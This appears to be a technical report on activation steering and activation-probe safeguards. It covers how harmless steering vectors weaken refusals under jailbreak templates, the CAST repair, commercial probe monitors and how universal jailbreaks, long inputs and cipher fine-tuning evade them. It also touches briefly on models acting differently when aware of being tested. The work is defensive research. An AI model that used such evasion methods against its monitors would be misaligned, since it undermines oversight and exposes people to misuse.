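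Asked about its preferences, a model in a fresh chat typically replies that it has none. After a long coding session, it may name Python. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. On 17 of 23 models, including reasoning models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did. The shift appeared early, did not grow steadily, and persisted after the agent's software condensed the earlier conversation to save space.

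This qualifies but doesn't overturn the finding that coding keeps models in character. Ding and colleagues measured the style of answers, whereas Lu and colleagues measured activations, and it is harmless for a model to say it likes Python. The consequences Ding and colleagues observed were practical. In plain chat after a long session, some models ignored instructions about output format and wrote much longer answers. Nobody knows yet whether these models had moved along anything like the Assistant Axis, or whether capping would reverse the change.

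Ding and colleagues tried a much simpler remedy than capping, inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected kind of answer. This worked on nearly all the models they tried it on. Control tests suggest that part of the effect came from the interruption itself rather than the reminder's content. An operator can add such a reminder to a served model without intervening on its activations, so capping should have to outperform it in a direct comparison before anyone accepts the extra engineering.

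### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Steering can also make a model less safe, even when the operator doesn't intend it and nobody outside can change the steering. The audits that show this use jailbreaks mostly to measure the effect. They run the same harmful requests on a model with and without steering, so any difference comes from the operator's own edit.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who hired human testers.) They made steering vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness from differences in average activations. With each vector applied, they gave the models 100 harmful requests, first plain and then inside two simple jailbreak templates, both public since 2023. On plain requests,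 steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

The table gives the average size of the change, in percentage points, for four Qwen2.5 models. The average covers all traits and steering strengths, and rises and falls do not cancel out.

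| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The averages support this for the templates, except that the effect of the first template peaks at 14 billion parameters. There is no such trend on plain requests, so an operator who tested only those would see little difference between a 3-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model.

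Other audits chose purposes closer to what a company might want. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models to comply more readily with ordinary requests or to produce output in JSON, a standard data format. They made both kinds of steering vector from harmless examples only. On 400 plain harmful requests, compliance steering raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering, whose purpose is unrelated to safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B.

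The benefits were small by comparison. Compliance steering reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless test requests from 2% to 0%. JSON steering was more useful, raising the share of valid output on Llama 2 from 61% to 74%. An automated jailbreak method succeeded on 77% of requests against unsteered Llama 2, 95% with compliance steering, and about 89% with JSON steering.

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, and used five different methods. The result for the common method of subtracting averages, on Llama 3.1 8B, shows how ordinary checks can mislead:

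| Measure on Llama 3.1 8B | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious questions answered | 84% | 92% |
| Safe responses to plain harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

The drop on plain harmful requests was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in knowledge and mathematics scores. Someone who ran only those tests would have approved the vector. The researchers had included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples used to make it, to preserve the model's caution. They saw the same pattern in an unrelated task, where models steered to trust supplied documents over their own memory did so but were also more easily misled by irrelevant text.

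### Why refusals weaken

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is that many steering vectors happen to point partly against the refusal direction. Adding a vector *v* at strength α changes an activation's component along the refusal direction *r* by

$$\alpha\,(v \cdot r)$$

Suppose *r* is (1, 0) and a vector for self-awareness is (−1, 3). Most of the vector is unrelated to refusal, but adding it once still lowers the refusal component by 1. A plain harmful request may produce a refusal signal so strong that the model still refuses after this reduction. If a jailbreak template has already weakened the signal, the same reduction can be enough to make the model answer. This would explain the much larger shifts under templates.

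In five of the six models, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how different vectors affected the success of one jailbreak template. In the smallest model, there was no relationship. A trait's meaning poorly predicted its effect on jailbreaks. Steering towards coordinating with other AIs, which sounds worrying, made models harder to jailbreak. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also pointed towards refusal, and models steered with it refused far more harmless requests.

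A correlation this strong suggests repairing the vector by subtracting the part that lies along the refusal direction. In the example, (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3). When Li and colleagues did this, the shifts in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap is evidently part of the cause but not all of it. A model may have several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and a vector cleared of one may still oppose the others. Later layers can also turn what remains of the vector into a shift away from refusal.

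Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found an effect that overlap does not seem to explain. They steered models along 1,000 random directions and got harmful answers in 1% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and request, where the unsteered models had given none. They also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, each meant to represent one recognisable concept. Of these, 817 made Llama 3.1 8B comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests. The harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, and the worst of them represented concepts such as brand identity.

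The two findings may be compatible, because the edits differ greatly in size. In their main test on Llama 3.1 8B, Korznikov and colleagues added a vector three quarters as long as the average activation. A vector that large could interfere with the model's recognition of a harmful request whatever its direction, while a smaller one would need to point against the refusal direction to weaken refusal. The model's MMLU score fell by less than 1% at that strength, so a test of general knowledge would not reveal the problem here either.

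Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a safety-trained model normally begins its refusal. A model that opens with a curly bracket, as JSON requires, has already passed the point where it would start to refuse, and it tends to continue as it began. This fits the other explanations, since a weaker refusal signal would also show up first in the opening words.

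### Removing the harmful part

In August 2026, two members of the group behind the Qwen audit published a better repair, called CAST (Li and Kasneci, 2026, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*). CAST still removes one direction from the steering vector, but it searches for the direction that causes the damage instead of assuming it is the known refusal direction.

The search uses three measurements. The first compares how likely the steered and unsteered models are to begin with refusal words such as "I cannot" on harmful requests, some of them inside jailbreak templates. The method aims to make the steered model at least as likely to do so as the unsteered one. The other two set limits. On prompts that bring out the intended trait, the output must stay close to that of the original steered model, and on harmless prompts, refusals must not become more likely than without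 steering. When the vector breaks a limit, the method gives that limit more weight until the vector meets it again.

The researchers tested the result on vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They used seven test conditions, including plain requests and three automated attacks that were not used in the search. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first the average and then the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack.

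| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| CAST | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

The difference is clearest in Llama's worst case, which was 51% after removing the standard refusal direction and 8% with CAST. Both Qwen models became slightly safer on average than without steering.

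After the repair, the vectors mostly kept their intended effect. The average change in the trait was at least as large as before on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama, and 88% as large on Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals of the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest rose by at most about four points compared with the original steering. Removing two, four or eight directions did not improve results overall. Removing two made attacks succeed slightly less often, but the vector lost more than half its effect.

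The benefit of these vectors can therefore be largely separated from their safety cost, but only because the search is constrained to preserve both safety and the benefit. When Li and Kasneci removed the limit on refusing harmless requests, these refusals rose by 13 points on Llama. Without either limit, they rose by 50 points, and the model was safe because it refused half of all requests.

The repair has been shown to work on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It may work less well on steering meant to reduce refusals, such as the vectors that Xiong and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé tested. The intended effect and the damage are different behaviours with a power-seeking vector, but with a compliance vector both consist of refusing less and differ only in which requests the model stops refusing. Xiong and colleagues made a first attempt at this harder case by including harmful prompts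 in the data used to build the vector, which reduced the damage in preliminary tests.

### What an operator should test

Adding steering to a model changes its safety properties, so an operator can't rely on tests of the unsteered version. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the exact configuration, with and without steering, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes. This applies to a repaired vector too.

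Goyal and Daumé divide the tests for side effects into three groups. The first checks general ability, such as fluency and mathematics. The second checks behaviour close to the target, such as whether a model steered to refuse less still refuses plain harmful requests. The third repeats those requests under jailbreaks, which is where most of the hidden damage in the audits appeared. Public jailbreak templates are enough for a first look and require almost no resources to run. The tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a vector that happens to point towards refusal will perform very well against every attack but also make the model refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

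The harmful requests need to be numerous and varied. The worst single feature that Korznikov and colleagues found made the model comply with 35 of 100 requests, and a feature that caused compliance in one category of harm often did nothing in another. A handful of test requests could easily miss such a feature. Even if the model refuses all of 100 requests, the true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could be as high as 3%.

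None of these single-message tests would reveal the failures that Lu and colleagues found in conversations about consciousness and loneliness. An operator whose product attracts such conversations should simulate them at realistic length, let the simulated user respond to what the model writes, and have people with clinical experience judge the replies. Capping needs the other tests too, because Lu and colleagues measured its effect on harmful requests only with persona-based jailbreaks. An edit that helps against those could still weaken refusals under a different kind of attack.

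## Evidence from safeguards on commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described safeguards that read their commercial models' activations. These are halting circuit breakers, in which a probe raises an alarm and, usually, a second check decides whether to stop the answer. None of the companies' accounts mentions steering or clamping the model that customers use.

Companies edit activations in their own laboratories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, includes experiments that steer the model against awareness of being graded and inhibit its internal representations of being tested. These edits are used to evaluate the model, not to protect users. Gray Swan AI's Cygnet comes closest to a commercial model that edits activations to protect users.

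The companies don't say why they prefer probes to edits, but there is a practical reason. A second check can overrule a probe's false alarm, with only a brief delay for the user. An edit changes the answer directly, with no second check to overrule it. Published results for activation capping and CounterSteer, the most promising edits so far, also cover only open-weight models.

### From alarm to blocked answer

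OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers in July 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models of that family. The cheapest model, Luna, runs without them. The procedure has four steps:

1. While the model generates an answer, the classifiers look for activation patterns which suggest that harmful content may be coming.
2. If they find one, the system pauses the stream of text to the user.
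3. A separate check determines whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the answer. If not, the text starts to flow again.

OpenAI uses this procedure only for higher-risk uses. It trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model.

A monitor that covers every conversation also uses activation classifiers. Its first tier only identifies the topic. Several fast classifiers, some of which read activations on Sol and Terra, look for content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If any of them flags such content, the conversation goes to the second tier, a language model trained to check responses against a list of threats and block high-risk responses.

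In this arrangement, the first tier can be imprecise because the second tier can dismiss its false alarms. But the second tier can't catch harmful conversations that the first tier misses, because it only checks conversations that the first tier flags.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company kept both uses of activation classifiers for Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released later that month, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, which implies that Sol has activation classifiers and Luna does not. Astra also has a new monitor for misaligned behaviour, but it inspects the model's written reasoning and actions.

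### Why probes are cheap and make different mistakes

The served model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only the computation needed to score them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

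Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their paper describes a system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

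$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score *z* is above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. A text classifier score of −3 brings *z* to −0.25 and the answer continues, while a score of −2 brings *z* to 0.2 and the system refuses. The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after the probe has flagged the exchange, and a mildly negative classifier score does not outweigh it.

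Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 without acting on its outputs. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one escalation in 100 would have led to a refusal. The system used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

A probe that scores an answer while it is being generated is harder to train than one that scores the finished text, because each training exchange is labelled harmful or harmless only as a whole. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% score on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was already highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not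 get an answer flagged. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them reduced it most.

Probes also tend to make different mistakes from text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The rankings of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the text classifier let through fewer attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights for the probe and text classifier did almost as well.

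A likely explanation is that a text classifier, usually a smaller model than the one it protects, has to interpret the conversation itself, while the probe uses the larger model's interpretation. The smaller model may misinterpret a disguised request, but the larger model has to interpret it well enough to answer it.

### How long inputs broke early probes

Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an older model, and report that the work informed probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's probe, those in the paper process the user's input but not the model's answer.

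The main problem was long inputs. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, but the researchers trained most of their probes on short ones because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Some probe designs that worked on short attacks missed nearly every attack that came with a large amount of code.

The simplest design scores every token and averages the scores, so a long input can dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens that score 4 each, and harmless tokens score −1 each. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.5, which is clearly above zero. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of about −0.997, almost identical to the −1 for harmless code.

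Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but any harmless token among the 900,000 could then score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues prefer a compromise that calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage still stands out, but a single high-scoring token usually does not.

The table shows errors in per cent. The last column covers short attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

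| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe (learned weights for the average) | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, highest score at runtime | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| Preferred design, highest window average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

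The third probe looks excellent in the first and last columns only because it flags inputs so readily. It flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, which no provider could accept. The preferred design fixed the problem with long inputs but still missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A combined system runs the probe first and passes uncertain requests, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone clears requests with very low scores and flags those with very high scores. This combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request, although the margins of error were wide.

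### Attacks on whole systems

OpenAI reports that, on GPT-5.6, its two-tier monitor flagged 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and included borderline conversations from real traffic and cases from the company's own investigations. The monitor probably flags a higher share of crude requests.

To test the safeguards against adaptive attackers, OpenAI and outside testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI took the best jailbreak its automated search had found and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks.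 OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to 0%.

That 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI had already studied when it made the changes. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggest that other attacks still worked. AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. In every round so far, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

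AISI had much more information than a real attacker would. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety model and the exact wording of the policies, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, whereas a customer sees only that an answer has stopped. The hours AISI needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would take. Its success still shows that the combined safeguards, including activation classifiers, had gaps that a text-only attack could exploit.

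AISI had also broken the safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before it had activation classifiers. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, one jailbreak obtained prohibited content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied. Adding the classifiers evidently did not end universal jailbreaks. It may have made them harder to find, but OpenAI changed other safeguards at the same time.

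Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the policies while preserving the model's abilities. The testers had some inside information, including feedback on which stage had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The system card's account of jailbreak testing does not include a test by AISI, whose team broke GPT-5.6 in every round.

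Training may also explain Astra's better results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models without their outer safeguards, so this improvement comes from training. An attacker who fails against Astra may have been stopped by the model's own refusal before testing the activation classifiers.

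Some of the added protection may also make the model less useful to legitimate users. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's system for Sonnet 4.5 held up well in a programme that paid people to try to break it. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and let them get answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a single attack that got answers this detailed to all eight.

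The version with the probe had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than an earlier system with two text classifiers and no probe, but the difference could easily be chance. The earlier system had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The saving in computing power is much clearer, since the version with the probe needed only about an eighth as much. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either system, but experts outside the programme later found one for the earlier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so one may also exist for the version with the probe.

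Anthropic's newer models have broader safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. After a false alarm, the user therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The classifiers are set cautiously and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's support pages, Fable 5.1 also checks every request and can pass it to an Opus model.

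Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of paid testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In its system card, Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". These results are encouraging for classifiers in general, but they are weaker evidence about probes, because Anthropic's announcement describes the classifiers only as separate AI systems and does not say whether any of them read activations.

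Wider experience at the AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that defences fail more slowly than they used to. AISI researcher Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers had broken every leading system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise finds that the best-protected models require longer and more sophisticated attacks, at least for some kinds of malicious request.

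### What the activation layer contributes

The tests with determined attackers all measured complete systems, in which the attacker had to get past the model's own refusals, the probes, the text classifiers and sometimes a safety model. The tests of probes alone used fixed attacks.

Anthropic's best result for a probe alone comes from a test on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced while attacking other systems. About 1.4% of the attacks got past a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This was better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as good as the larger one, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even if the user would already have received something useful by then.

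None of the people behind those exchanges was trying to fool the probe. Defences on open-weight models often failed when attackers tried to fool them. Commercial probes may be more robust because they use larger models and far more training data, but a 1.4% failure rate on old attacks is not evidence that they are.

A direct test would repeat the same adaptive attack with the activation classifiers on and off. Providers could do this, since in earlier work on biological risks, OpenAI let AISI switch off selected safeguards to examine individual parts of the system. But OpenAI's published recall figures for GPT-5.6 cover the whole monitor, and its CyberGym tests measured all the safeguards together.

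Even if such a test showed that determined attackers can get past the probe, the probe could still be worth having, because it can reduce the cost of monitoring enough for a provider to check every conversation and may catch attacks that a text classifier misses. The provider also runs the probe out of the attacker's reach, so the first two of the four conditions hold.

### Retries, bans and long tasks

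How much a partly reliable safeguard is worth depends on how many times an attacker can try and how many successes they need. Suppose a system catches 80% of harmful attempts, close to OpenAI's recall in cybersecurity. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

$$1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

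The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20% for a single attempt, 67% for five and almost 99% for 20. The system therefore only delays someone who needs one answer and can keep trying.

Banning accounts changes the odds, especially if the attacker needs many answers. The table gives the attacker's chance of success under three policies.

| Policy | Needs one harmful answer | Needs ten harmful answers |
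|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, no bans | 98.8% | 0.26% |
| Ban at the third alarm | 48.8% | about 1 in 220,000 |
| Ban at the first alarm | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |

In the last row, for example, an attacker who needs ten answers must get ten consecutive answers past the system. The probability of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. The result in the first row depends on the limit of 20 attempts. Without a limit, an attacker would need about 50 attempts on average to collect ten answers.

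OpenAI relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required rises exponentially if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems at several stages, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder the attacker.

The assumption that attempts are independent understates the attacker's chances, because someone who finds wording that works can use it again. If a universal jailbreak gets past the system 95% of the time, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even with a ban at the first alarm. Almost all of the difficulty is then in finding the jailbreak, which the attacker can do on other accounts before starting the real task. Testers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and AISI's results matter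 more than an average detection rate of 80% or 95%.

Layers are not independent of one another either. Two layers that miss 20% and 10% of attacks would together miss only 2% if their errors were independent. But if the first layer also misses every attack that the second misses, together they miss 10%, and the first layer adds nothing.

OpenAI's figures suggest how much the misses of two checks can overlap. In cybersecurity, its monitor's recall was 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for the model's output. If these figures come from the same cases, and the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check caught it, independent checks would together have missed about 5%. The monitor missed 19.4%, almost as many as the output check missed alone (20.2%). In biology, independent checks would have missed 1.3%, and the monitor missed 5.2%. Anthropic's rankings suggest that an activation probe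 and a text classifier may share fewer misses than these two checks do, but multiplying their miss rates would still make the combination look better than it is.

A ban also stops an attacker only until they get a new account. If each account is banned at its first alarm, an attacker who has ten accounts and needs one answer has an 89% chance of getting it. Checking identities, requiring payment details and linking accounts that belong to the same person all make new accounts harder to get. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole product. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are spread over many requests.

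A provider can't ban users at their first alarm, because honest users set off alarms too. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured, someone who sends 1,000 queries has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal, again assuming independence. In practice, false alarms probably mostly affect the same people, such as biologists and security researchers. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour and may send it for automated or human review. It can then limit the account's access or make the model stricter before resorting to a ban. Vetted researchers can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

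## Experiments with customers who can fine-tune a served model

A customer who fine-tunes a served model gives the provider a set of training examples, each pairing an input with the desired answer. The customer can often also choose a few settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. The provider runs the training, keeps the new weights and hosts the model, so it can run its probes and steering code on the customer's model, and the customer can't switch them off. But the provider's engineers fitted those interventions to the original model's activations, and the fine-tuned model's activations may differ. Of the four conditions for stopping an adversary, the first two hold and the other two are in doubt.

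*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) describes what an attacker and a provider can each do. The attacker uploads a dataset designed to produce a model that answers harmful requests. The provider can screen the dataset, add safety examples to the training or monitor the finished model. Screening alone is not enough, because harmful data can look harmless and training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Any defence must still let the model learn what honest customers want to teach it.

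In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users, in a notice added to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its user forum. Other companies fine-tune and host open-weight models for their customers. The co-founder of one such company claims that some customers retrain their models every day or even every few hours, in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026). A hostile customer could download an open-weight model instead, but Sel, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan-Speak* that matching a leading model this way means hosting hundreds of billions of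 parameters, which an API makes unnecessary.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a probe

Customers can accidentally break a probe by fine-tuning the model for a legitimate purpose. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight chat models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then fine-tuned the models for ordinary purposes, such as following instructions or removing personal information from text. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Duan then applied the same probes, without changing them, to the fine-tuned models.

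The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the cases. In 14% of the cases, it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, probes for harmfulness were less so, and probes for refusal were the most stable. Compressing a model to save memory also alters its weights, but it rarely did much damage.

The information was usually still there. In a test of 42 cases, a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix *A* that turns each new activation *h′* back into approximately the old one:

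$$A h' \approx h$$

The old probe then reads *Ah′* instead of *h′*. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test. A case counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70.

Fine-tuning can also make a probe less useful without changing its AUROC, which measures only whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. A deployed probe also needs a threshold, and fine-tuning can shift all the scores relative to it. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1, the AUROC stays the same, but the probe catches only 37% of the harmful requests. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, the probe flags 9% of the harmless ones.

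Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in real models. When the developer's new release of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced an earlier one, a probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC stayed above 0.97. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, which is closer to what a customer does. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its 1% target. After 25 steps on a dataset about safe behaviour, it was 21 times the target, or about a fifth of harmless requests. Longer training did not make the shift worse.

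In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes from four base models, which have no chat training yet, on chat and reasoning models derived from them. Tsatsos judged the probes reusable based on their AUROC, but Shire and Kim note that on the reasoning models they flagged more harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Customers who train a model to use a code

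The customers in these tests meant no harm, but Youstra and colleagues also studied hostile customers, who train a model to exchange harmful requests and answers in a code that text filters can't read. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately for each of seven codes, and on harmless datasets covering conversation, protein biology and general knowledge.

Their probe is a linear classifier on the last token's activation at layer 32. They trained it on activations from eight of the fine-tuning datasets, four harmless and four coded, so that it would learn a signal common to the different models. They then tested it on new prompts in the same four codes and in three codes it had not been trained on.

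| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, four familiar codes | Harmful requests caught, three unfamiliar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the test sets for the harmless fine-tunes. Two of the unfamiliar codes were closely related to familiar ones. The third came from a different family, and the probe still caught 99.5% of requests in it. The two language models were given examples of coded text and told to watch for it, so the comparison was not unfair to them. A separate model may be unable to read the code, while the fine-tuned model can read it but could have been taught to give false verdicts, because the customer chose its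 training data.

Sel and colleagues found that a customer with fine-tuning access could teach a model a code and get harmful answers past text classifiers, including Anthropic's, with little loss of the model's ability. Activation probes did much better. A probe trained only on uncoded text had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the fine-tuned models, because the harmful meaning shows up in a model's activations once it has learned the code. The probe did no better than chance on the original models, which had never learned the code, but this shouldn't matter because a model that can't decode a request can't help with it.

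Youstra and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on uncoded text was not enough, and that adding a single family of codes to the training data greatly improved detection. The different measures may explain the disagreement. Youstra and colleagues counted correct decisions, which depend on a threshold, while Sel and colleagues reported AUROC, which does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The studies also used different models and kinds of harmful request.

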